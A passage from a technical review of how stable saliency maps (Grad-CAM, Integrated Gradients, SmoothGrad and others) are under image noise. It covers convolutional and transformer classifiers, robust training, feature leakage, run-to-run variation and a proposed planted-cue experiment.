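| 5 | 0.89 | 18.6% | 0.090 | 22.3% | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 23.6% | 0.075 | 2.1% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 25.6% | 0.072 | 1.2% | 0.004 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 28.1% | 0.063 | 2.1% | 0.004 |

As the noise weakens, the peak of the map falls inside the damaged area more often, but the overlap mostly shrinks. The average distance between the peak and the centre of the damage also grows, from 20% to 27% of the image diagonal. Noise would therefore appear to harm the maps if a paper reported only the first measure, but might appear to help them if it reported only the overlap.

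Removing the noise worsened the results at λ = 10 and above. At λ = 40, the denoised slices were almost identical to the originals (SSIM 0.987), yet the map's peak was inside the damage in only 2% of slices, and average precision fell to 0.51. On a second set of scans, the classifier was close to chance on clean images and did better on noisy ones. It may have been trained on noisy images, but its training history is unavailable.

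This undermines the usual noise sweep's assumption that the clean map is the right reference. For this classifier, a noisy map that closely resembled the clean one might be less informative than one that didn't. The classifier was also poorly calibrated and, at the usual threshold of 0.5, detected at most 12.8% of the damaged slices. Ghosal and colleagues computed maps for only one noise sample per setting, so the results show which regions Grad-CAM highlighted for one unusual network rather than how stable its maps are.

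### Vision transformers

Results from convolutional networks don't carry over reliably to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 map methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer variants, using the same data and settings for each and measuring stability by max-sensitivity. Grad-CAM and its relatives were much less stable on transformers where every patch can attend to every other.

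FASS found the reverse for one such transformer, ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM was the most stable of its four methods on every dataset. The measures could explain part of the conflict, because max-sensitivity depends on the size of the map values unless the experimenter rescales the maps. The choice of layer may matter even more. A standard ViT-B/16 computes the class scores from a single extra token, the class token, after the last block. The patch outputs of that block don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero, and a Grad-CAM map built from them would be blank for every image. Such a map could score as perfectly stable, or as very unstable if the measure divides by a number close to zero. Both benchmarks take Grad-CAM from the final block, so a useful comparison requires knowing which values inside that block each benchmark used.

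Attention Rollout was consistently stable in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, but located objects poorly. It combines the attention weights of successive layers, which record how much each patch draws on the others:

$$R_L=\tfrac12(A_L+I)R_{L-1}$$

Here $A_L$ holds the attention weights of layer $L$, averaged over its attention heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The formula contains no class score, so Attention Rollout, like Eigen-CAM, gives the same map for every class. Its stability therefore can't show that it explains a particular prediction.

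Repetto and colleagues tested two methods designed for transformers. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers and works at the pixel level. LibraGrad, which they combined with Grad-CAM++, adjusts the backward pass. The results below are for speckle noise on the skin images.

| Transformer | Agreement: AttnLRP, LibraGrad | SSIM: AttnLRP, LibraGrad | Distance: AttnLRP, LibraGrad |
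|---|---|---|---|
| MedViT | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.58, 0.67 | 9.8, 34.7 |
| DeiT | 0.60, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.35 | 10.8, 68.8 |
| PiT | 0.64, 0.74 | 0.45, 0.51 | 12.4, 68.3 |
| ViT | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.45 | 11.8, 69.4 |

Of the two transformer methods, LibraGrad scores better than AttnLRP on all four networks by agreement, AttnLRP scores better on all four by distance, and each scores better on two by SSIM. The SSIM results were more consistent on convolutional networks, where Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients in every speckle test.

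Pixel-level methods may even do better on transformers. In FASS, Integrated Gradients had its highest overall score on ViT-B/16 for all three datasets, between 0.53 and 0.57. There is still little evidence from full noise sweeps. Kanamugire and Djoumessi left their transformer out of the measurements and only observed that its Grad-CAM maps looked stable under noise.

### How much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its coarse grid

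On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM usually beats Integrated Gradients when scored by SSIM or rank correlation. This is the most consistent result in these benchmarks, though it reverses under unscaled Euclidean distance. The order within each family of methods is less settled. For example, Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM under speckle noise in most of Repetto and colleagues' tests and in Sarkar and colleagues' ranking, but not in COSE.

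A simple model shows how much a coarse grid could contribute. Suppose a pixel-level map consists of a part that noise leaves alone and a part that noise replaces with independent values at each pixel. If the correlation between clean and noisy maps is 0.21, as for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet in FASS, the changing part has 3.76 times the variance of the stable part. Now average both maps over cells of 32 by 32 pixels. If the stable part consists of uniform blocks $L$ pixels wide, the new correlation is

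$$r=\frac{1}{1+3.76/L^2}$$

| Width of the stable blocks | Correlation after averaging |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.21 |
| 2 pixels | 0.52 |
| 4 pixels | 0.81 |
| 8 pixels | 0.94 |

Averaging over blocks eight pixels wide would by itself raise Integrated Gradients to about Grad-CAM's score of 0.93, without changing what the map measures. Averaging would not help if the stable part were as fine as the noise. The model uses Pearson rather than Spearman correlation and ignores the other changes that FASS makes to the images, so it shows only that the grid could explain the whole gap.

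A coarse grid isn't enough to make a map stable. LIME's maps have only about 100 patches, yet they have the lowest SSIM in FASS. The patches' borders can move with the noise, and LIME adds sampling noise of its own, while Grad-CAM's cells stay in place. Grad-CAM is also far less stable on some networks than on others. On the skin images with speckle noise, its SSIM is 0.68 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for ConvNeXt. A coarse grid can hide small changes in the map, but the map still changes when the features that the network detects change a lot.

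A direct test would be to average the Integrated Gradients maps over Grad-CAM's grid before comparing them. Neither FASS nor Repetto and colleagues did this. If the averaged maps were as stable as Grad-CAM's, a user could get the same stability from either method by giving up detail.

New pixel-level methods may also narrow the gap. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its method with several baselines on six networks, using max-sensitivity, a local Lipschitz score and relative input stability. For every network and score, the middle half of the method's results doesn't overlap with any baseline's. This is stronger evidence than a difference between averages, but it concerns stability, not faithfulness.

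## What stable and unstable maps indicate about the features a model uses

A noise sweep can seem to test the classifier as well as its saliency maps. On this view, a classifier whose maps stay the same as noise increases must rely on features that survive noise, such as large shapes, while one whose maps scatter must rely on fragile features, such as fine texture.

But a map can scatter for at least three other reasons. The class score may be strongly curved near the image, the map method may add variation of its own, or the noisy image may be so unlike the training images that the network's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change the model while keeping the map method, or control which features the model can use.

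### Fine features are not always fragile

Averaging explains why large shapes tend to survive noise. A 32 by 32 region contains 1,024 pixels, so noise at σ = 0.1 typically changes its mean brightness by about 0.003. The same noise typically changes the difference between two neighbouring pixels by about 0.14.

A fine texture can survive too if it covers enough pixels. Suppose a faint checkerboard makes alternate pixels in the same region 0.02 brighter and 0.02 darker. A filter that matches the checkerboard also averages 1,024 pixels, so its response is 0.02 with noise of 0.003. How well an ideal filter of this kind detects a pattern depends only on the pattern's Euclidean length relative to σ, however fine the pattern is. The checkerboard has a length of 0.64, while a solid mark of ten pixels, each 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, has a length of 0.32, so noise hides the mark more easily.

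A fragile feature doesn't necessarily produce an unstable map either. Two hypothetical classifiers for 32 by 32 grey images illustrate this. The first is linear and detects whether a faint checkerboard (±0.005) starts with a bright or a dark pixel, which is the only difference between its two classes. The second separates images with a mean brightness of 0.4 from images with a mean brightness of 0.6. Its score is ten times the mean brightness, minus 5, plus a ripple of $0.0001\sin(100x_i)$ for each pixel. The ripples can change the score by at most about 0.1, while the brightness sets it to about −1 or 1. The table assumes that the pixel values are spread evenly over the ripple's cycle.

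| σ | Checkerboard: correct predictions | Checkerboard: map correlation | Brightness: correct predictions | Brightness: map correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The classifier that uses the fragile texture has perfectly stable gradient maps, while the one that uses overall brightness has maps that vary widely under invisible noise. Real networks are neither linear nor so regularly rippled, but the example shows that inferring features from map stability requires assuming that a network's score curves more strongly when its features are fragile.

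### Maps from robust classifiers

Adversarial training lets researchers change the model while keeping the map method the same. *SAM* compared input-gradient maps from ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classifiers with maps from adversarially trained versions of both. The experiment used 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly, and a noisy version of each. Noise changed the adversarially trained classifiers' maps less, as measured by SSIM, Spearman correlation and a correlation of edge patterns.

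The paper writes the noise as N(0, 0.1), where 0.1 could be the standard deviation or the variance (σ ≈ 0.32). Its SmoothGrad formula puts the standard deviation in the same position, so σ = 0.1 is more likely. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale. If the noise was added after normalisation, σ = 0.1 would be about 0.023 on the 0–1 scale.

The 36-fold ratio of Spearman correlations mentioned earlier doesn't show how stable the robust classifiers' maps were, since correlations of 0.36 and 0.01 would give the same ratio as 0.90 and 0.025. The paper shows the ordinary classifiers' correlations only as bars in a chart, but with a ratio that high, the pixel rankings in their noisy maps must have had almost no correlation with the original rankings.

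This could support the link between stable maps and robust features, because adversarial training restricts which features a network can use. The training attacks had a Euclidean length of up to 3 on the 0–1 scale, which is enough to erase any pattern with a length below 3, so the network gains little by relying on such patterns. Random noise at σ = 0.1 is far less effective, because it moves the image by only about 0.1 along any one pattern. A pattern of length 1 would be useless under attack but ten times larger than the noise along it. An ordinary classifier could rely on many such patterns and still resist the noise in this experiment, in which case fragile features wouldn't explain why its maps scatter.

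Curvature is a strong alternative explanation, since Dombrowski and colleagues made gradient maps much more stable by training networks to have lower curvature. Adversarial training may also lower curvature, and *SAM* doesn't separate this effect from a change in features. *SAM* also reports no retention rate, so changed predictions could account for some of the difference.

The robust networks were also much less accurate. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 56.3% on the full validation set, and GoogLeNet's from 68.9% to 50.9%. The comparison of maps covers only images that the robust networks still classified correctly, and these images are probably easier than average.

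The advantage of robust classifiers also depends on the map method. When *SAM* changed LIME's random seed and number of samples, the robust classifiers' maps were not consistently more stable across the three similarity measures. With a method that slides a grey patch over the image, large changes in patch size gave an average SSIM of 0.82 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.69 for the robust one. If robust networks had steadier maps simply because they used larger shapes, methods that hide whole patches might be expected to show the same advantage. However, these tests changed the method's settings rather than the image, so they are only indirect evidence about noise.

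Some map methods make different classifiers look more alike. The average SSIM between the gradient maps of the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 was 0.239, but it rose to 0.377 when guided backpropagation replaced the gradient for the ordinary network. Resemblance to a robust classifier's map is therefore not good evidence that a network uses the same features.

### Map changes relative to output changes

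Bhusal and colleagues trained some networks normally, some adversarially, and some adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block sits near the start of the network. It blurs the feature maps with a 3 by 3 filter, passes them through a learned layer that mixes the channels, and adds the result to the original maps. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They tested on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly.

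Under Gaussian noise, the normally trained networks had the least stable maps, as measured by SSIM. Adversarial training improved stability and smoothing improved it further, most clearly on ImageNette. All comparisons used pairs in which the model's prediction stayed the same.

Part of the improvement could come from SSIM, which tends to be higher for sparse maps. Bhusal and colleagues measure sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 if all the saliency is in a single pixel. Adversarial training raised the index for gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNette it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, so sparsity probably doesn't explain the improvement there.

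Relative output stability (ROS) gave a different result. It divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Map method | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
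| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm this kind of stability and that smoothing restores it. "Restores" is too strong. Smoothing lowers ROS in all six comparisons, but never to the level of normal training, and for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 it recovers only 0.01 of the 0.22 lost. (Another table in the paper gives 4.16 in place of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than normal training.)

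ROS can rise without the maps becoming less stable. Its denominator is the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is supposed to reduce. If the training halved the change in the map but cut the change in the scores to a third, ROS would rise by 50%. Sparser maps could also raise ROS, because it gives the most weight to pixels with little saliency. The two results are therefore compatible, since the maps may change less under noise and still change more relative to the output.

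The ImageNette differences may also be too small to interpret. By the printed formula, the Gaussian filter in the smoothing block has a standard deviation of about 34 pixels for a 224-pixel image, but the filter is only three pixels wide. Its nine weights are therefore almost equal, making it practically the same as the mean filter that Bhusal and colleagues tested separately. Yet the two filters gave ROS values of 2.77 and 2.52 for the gradient, and 5.59 and 5.03 for Integrated Gradients. Both gaps are larger than those between normal and adversarial training (0.14 and 0.04). Random variation between training runs could explain all these differences, and the paper gives no results from repeated runs.

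Blurring the feature maps should weaken the network's response to fine detail and make the class score less curved. Either effect could stabilise the saliency maps, so smoothing doesn't show which features matter either.

In the user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored two statements from 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

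| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These ratings show which maps people found convincing, not which maps were right about the network. Participants trusted the two adversarially trained networks more because their maps looked better, but both networks made about twice as many errors on clean test images as the normally trained one. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 90.9% with normal training, 80.5% with adversarial training and 80.8% with smoothing.

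### Noise that leads away from natural images

Robust classifiers' gradient maps often show recognisable outlines of objects. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute this to how a network responds to changes that lead away from natural images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly altering the shape of an ear, produce another plausible photograph, but most produce only grain. If natural images near a CIFAR-10 picture varied in 100 of the 3,072 possible directions, about 97% of the squared length of random noise would lie in directions that lead away from them.

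A network has off-manifold robustness if its output changes less under noise that leads away from natural images than under noise that stays among them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score $f$, $g_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that points away from natural images, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the corresponding part of the noise $u$. Weak noise changes the score by about $g^\top u$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

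If the left side is small, the right side must be small too. A network that is insensitive to the noise therefore has a gradient that points along changes found in real images, so its map resembles parts of the image.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which changes are natural. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to unnatural changes than to natural ones. More robust training reduced sensitivity to unnatural changes while sensitivity to natural ones stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity to natural changes also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like real image structure at an intermediate level of robustness, judging by their similarity to gradients from a diffusion model, a network that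 generates images by removing noise.

A robust and an ordinary classifier might use the same features in photographs but respond differently to noise. That would explain why their maps look different, even if neither relies more than the other on large shapes or fine texture. The very strongly trained networks suggest that a network could also have very stable maps because it responds less to everything, including the differences between classes, and has stopped using useful information.

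This theory doesn't fully explain stability. The formula describes where the gradient points at one image, not how fast it changes as noise alters the image. A linear classifier's gradient could point almost entirely away from natural images and still give an identical map at every noise level. Stable maps also require low curvature or a similar property. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous explanation for why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. They suggest that reducing sensitivity to natural changes makes it harder to fit the training labels, while reducing sensitivity to unnatural changes does not.

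### Saliency where a feature could have been

Even a stable gradient map can highlight a region that the prediction doesn't depend on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the relevant region. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

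Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit. The robust networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit, but the ordinary networks' maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, in which the map for one image also highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images. When they always placed the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit too.

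They prove a version of this for a simplified dataset with $d$ blocks. The signal appears in one of the first $d/2$ blocks, and every block contains a little random noise. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they show that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient behaves the same way for every image, whatever its noise. The gradient has equal magnitude in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. A map of these magnitudes would therefore be perfectly stable under that noise, but it would never show which block contained the signal.

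A stable map may show the regions a network generally uses to detect a feature, without necessarily showing which part of a given image determined the prediction.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradient maps on ordinary image datasets. They trained new networks on images that kept only the most salient pixels or only the least salient ones, and compared their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, those that ordinary ResNets' gradient maps ranked least salient gave higher accuracy than those ranked most salient. For robust networks, the most salient pixels gave higher accuracy. The new networks could have used information that the original ones ignored, so this isn't a direct test of what the originals relied on. But if an ordinary gradient map ranks informative pixels below uninformative ones, keeping that ranking under noise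 has little value.

### Fine patterns from pooling and striding

Some of the fine grain in a gradient map comes from how the network shrinks its feature maps, not from texture in the photograph. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so all of the gradient goes to that value's position. Noise can change which position that is. If the two largest values differ by 0.05 and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, their order reverses in about 24% of noisy copies. The gradient then jumps to the other position, although the pooled value usually changes little. The map looks unstable even if the network is using a large shape.

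Striding, which moves a filter by more than one pixel at a time, can have the opposite effect. A 3 by 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once. This leaves a regular grid in the gradient map whatever the image shows. If the contributions to the gradient are independent with random signs, the grid alone produces a correlation of about 0.09 between the absolute values of two otherwise unrelated maps.

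Fine grain in a saliency map is weak evidence that a network relies on fine texture, whether or not the grain changes under noise. An experimenter can check for a fixed grid by averaging the maps of many unrelated images.

### Differences between training runs

The map for the same image can also change when the network is retrained. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNette with different random starting weights and different orders of the training images. The networks all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same photograph could highlight almost entirely different areas.

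For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the average of the 30 networks' maps and the standard deviation at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the Euclidean length of the average map divided by that of the standard-deviation map. A ratio of $r$ implies a cosine similarity of roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$ between two networks' maps, shown in the last column. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of other pixels. SmoothGrad here smooths Integrated Gradients, not the plain gradient.

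| Map method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Grad-CAM maps seem to agree best between runs, but they normally contain no negative values, which raises the similarity expected by chance (0.64 for the absolute values of Gaussian maps). The similarity is still well above that for the last layer, but not for the earlier layer.

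Random starting weights only partly explain why maps differ between runs. When the networks shared starting weights and differed only in the other random choices of training, the ratio for the gradient rose from 0.69 to just 0.83. In smaller networks, agreement improved with width and declined with depth. Adding ReLU units or max pooling sharply reduced agreement, as one would expect if maps also differ because ReLU units switch on or off and max pooling selects different inputs.

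Woerl and colleagues stress that this variation doesn't make the maps wrong. Two networks may have learned different features, and each map may be right about its own network. In that case, a map describes one network, not the photographs or the task. Alternatively, the networks may use the same feature but differ in fine details of the score that hardly affect predictions. The maps alone can't show which explanation is correct.

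For a noise sweep, this means that each of the 30 networks could have stable maps, but the features those maps mark as important could differ from network to network. Any claim that an architecture or a training method makes a model use robust features therefore needs several training runs. *SAM* tested only one robust version of each of two architectures, but its effect was so large that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Such variation could explain differences as small as those in ROS on ImageNette.

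### A test with planted cues

To test whether stable maps indicate robust features, an experimenter needs to know which feature the network uses. The simplest way to know is to plant one. The experimenter assigns each background image a random class label, so that nothing in the background predicts the class, and then adds a cue that does predict it.

The cues should vary in scale and strength separately, because a fine cue isn't necessarily fragile. For example, a coarse cue could brighten a 16 by 16 patch for one class and darken it for the other. A fine cue could be a checkerboard of the same size that starts with a bright pixel for one class and a dark pixel for the other. Both cues could have a strong version that changes each pixel by 0.1 and a weak version that changes it by 0.02.

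On a plain grey background, an ideal detector would be equally accurate with coarse and fine cues of the same strength:

| Cue | Accuracy at σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, coarse or fine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak, coarse or fine | 99.9% | 95% | 79% |

In photographs, natural differences in brightness would hide the coarse cue more than the fine one. The experimenter would then need to adjust the strengths of the cues until networks trained on each lose accuracy at the same noise levels.

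The next step is to verify that each network uses its cue. Removing the cue should reduce accuracy to 50%, swapping it for the other class's cue should reverse the predictions, and replacing the background should leave them unchanged. It is also worth testing parts of the cue, because a network might detect a checkerboard from only a few pixels and be more fragile than one would expect from the full pattern.

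In the noise sweep, the experimenter then records accuracy, retention rate and map similarity at each noise level, for several networks per cue. The experimenter should also record how much of the saliency falls on the cue, since a map can be stable while highlighting something else. To test the rival explanations, the experimenter would repeat the sweep with other map methods and other kinds of training.

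| Explanation for unstable maps | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fragile features | Weak cues give less stable maps than strong cues under every kind of training, and maps and accuracy decline at similar noise levels |
| Strong curvature | With the same cue, training for low curvature makes the maps more stable but changes accuracy under noise much less |
| Noisy map method | On the same network, some methods give unstable maps and others don't, and repeated runs on the clean image may already differ |
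| Unfamiliar images | With the same cue, training on noisy images makes the maps more stable, mainly at the noise levels used in training |

If networks that use fine cues gave less stable maps than networks that use coarse cues of equal strength, that would support a link between map stability and the scale of the cues. It would not support a link with fragility, because both kinds of network would be equally resistant to noise.

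Several explanations could be partly right, and some comparisons overlap. For example, training on noisy images also tends to make a network's score smoother, so the experimenter would need to measure curvature in those networks too. Adversarial training is a poor choice for the weak cues, because an attack of only 0.02 per pixel could erase them. The main advantage of this experiment over existing comparisons of robust and ordinary classifiers is that only the planted cue predicts the class, so a network can't switch to a different feature when the training changes.

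Two of the studies above come close to this design. Shah and colleagues planted a feature and checked by intervention that the networks used it, but their main experiments compare maps of clean images. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in the output, not in the maps.

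BlockMNIST would be an easy place to start because its code and data are public. Testing an ordinary network at increasing noise levels could show whether its map keeps highlighting the irrelevant block. If it does, and the predictions still depend only on the digit, the map would be stable but would highlight a feature the model doesn't use.

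## Smoothing, stability and faithfulness

SmoothGrad often produces a more stable map without retraining the network, by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. But the averaged map describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes, and a method can become more and more stable until its maps carry no information about the network.

### SmoothGrad explains a blurred classifier

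With enough noise samples, SmoothGrad's average approaches an expected value. Averaging and taking the gradient can then swap places:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla S_c^{\sigma}(x),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $S_c^{\sigma}(x)$ is the average class score over all noisy copies of $x$, which is a Gaussian blur of the score function rather than of the photograph. SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of this blurred score. Yeh and colleagues point out that it would therefore be the ordinary gradient map for anyone who made predictions by averaging the classifier's scores over noisy copies.

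The swap also works for ReLU networks, because their scores are continuous even where the gradient jumps. It fails if the software takes absolute values before averaging or clips the noisy images.

Blurring multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so it removes fine ripples and keeps broad trends. The slope of the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(100x)$, swings between −1 and 1. After blurring with σ = 0.02, it swings between −0.14 and 0.14, and at σ = 0.05 it practically disappears.

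In the earlier two-pixel example, $S=x_A+x_B+5x_B^2$, blurring only adds the constant $5\sigma^2$ to the score. This doesn't change the gradient at any input, so pixel B's map value is as unstable as before. SmoothGrad helps only if the instability comes from details of the score function that are narrow compared with $\sigma$.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, SmoothGrad multiplies each unit's contribution by $\Phi(t/\sigma)$, where $t$ is the distance from the image to the unit's switching boundary. The contribution therefore changes gradually near the boundary instead of jumping between zero and its full size. The table shows the typical change in this contribution, as a share of its full size, after adding noise with σ = 0.05 to the image. SmoothGrad itself uses σ = 0.1 and unlimited samples.

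| Distance from the boundary | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (just on) | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

Smoothing makes the nearest unit much steadier but the furthest unit less steady, because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, and even the furthest unit is off in some of them.

SmoothGrad's usual noise levels can be strong enough to change a network's predictions. Some of the gradients it averages may then come from noisy copies that the network classifies differently from the original image. Users should check that the network's average output over the noisy copies still predicts the class they want to explain.

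### The series expansion

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand it in a Taylor series, which in compact form is

$$\hat M_c = M_c+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta M_c+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 M_c+\cdots$$

The operator Δ sums the second derivatives over all pixels. Odd-order terms vanish because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues find that the series contains only the original map and higher derivatives, with no smoothing term.

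But this series is the Taylor expansion of a Gaussian blur, so its terms together smooth the map. At a narrow peak, for example, $\Delta M_c$ is negative, so the first correction lowers the peak. For the ripple at σ = 0.01, the series is 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − …, which converges to 0.61, the factor the blur formula gives.

At higher noise levels, the first few terms of the series are a poor guide to the result. At σ = 0.05, individual terms for the same ripple reach about 30,000, but they cancel to almost zero when summed. Inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, all the correction terms are zero, so the series misses the effect of units switching on or off. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they consider the series too computationally intensive to evaluate.

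Their second result concerns VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of the mean. Its series contains no gradient term, and under weak noise its value at pixel $i$ is about $\sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, the earlier formula for the instability of the gradient map at that pixel. VarGrad therefore shows where the gradient is unstable, not which pixels matter most. For a linear classifier, it is zero everywhere, however strongly the pixels affect the score.

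### When smoothing improves faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing limits max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small neighbourhood. For a smoothed map $M_k$, which averages the maps of nearby images $z$ with weights $k(x,z)$,

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(M_k,x,r)\le\int\text{SENS}_{\max}(M,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The smoothed map can't be more sensitive at $x$ than the original map is on average around $x$. But smoothing doesn't always reduce sensitivity at $x$ itself, as the most distant unit in the table above shows.

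They measure faithfulness by infidelity, the squared error when the map predicts how much the score falls after someone subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the image:

$$\text{INFD}(M,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top M(x)-[S(x)-S(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

A second theorem bounds the infidelity of the smoothed map:

$$\text{INFD}(M_k,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int\text{INFD}(M,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

$C_1$ is small if the score's response to the perturbation varies little between neighbouring images relative to the map's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small if those errors have opposite signs and cancel. The bound guarantees lower infidelity than the neighbourhood average when $C_2$ is below $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$. For example, if $C_1$ is 0.04, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. The printed condition, $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2$, is too loose because the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below ¼.

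In the experiments, they averaged 200 copies of each image with uniform noise of up to ±0.2. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Images | Map method | Max-sensitivity: plain, smoothed | Infidelity: plain, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × image | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
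| ImageNet | Gradient × image | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| ImageNet | Guided backpropagation | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both scores in every case, but in two of these rows one of the scores didn't change. On ImageNet, smoothing improved stability without worsening infidelity, which hardly changed.

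The result depends on the size of the perturbation. The ImageNet experiments removed squares 10 to 30 pixels wide. The paper also proves that as the perturbation shrinks to a tiny change in one pixel, the plain gradient becomes the map with the lowest infidelity, so smoothing can reduce infidelity only for larger changes.

In their toy example, a score depends on two features, $a$ and $b$, and its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9), the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which predicts that changing $b$ won't affect the score. But raising $b$ by 4 increases the score to 18. SmoothGrad over a wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase. If $b$ rises by only 0.05, the score stays at 16, as the plain gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad wrongly predicts a slight increase.

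Lower infidelity didn't make the smoothed maps more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier that relied on pictures of birds and frogs and another that relied on the captions beside them. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the maps which half of the image each classifier used. Smoothing lowered the gradient map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47% to 50%, which is what guessing would give. A map optimised for infidelity reached 88%, but it had an advantage because its optimisation used perturbations that removed exactly one half of the image.

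### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

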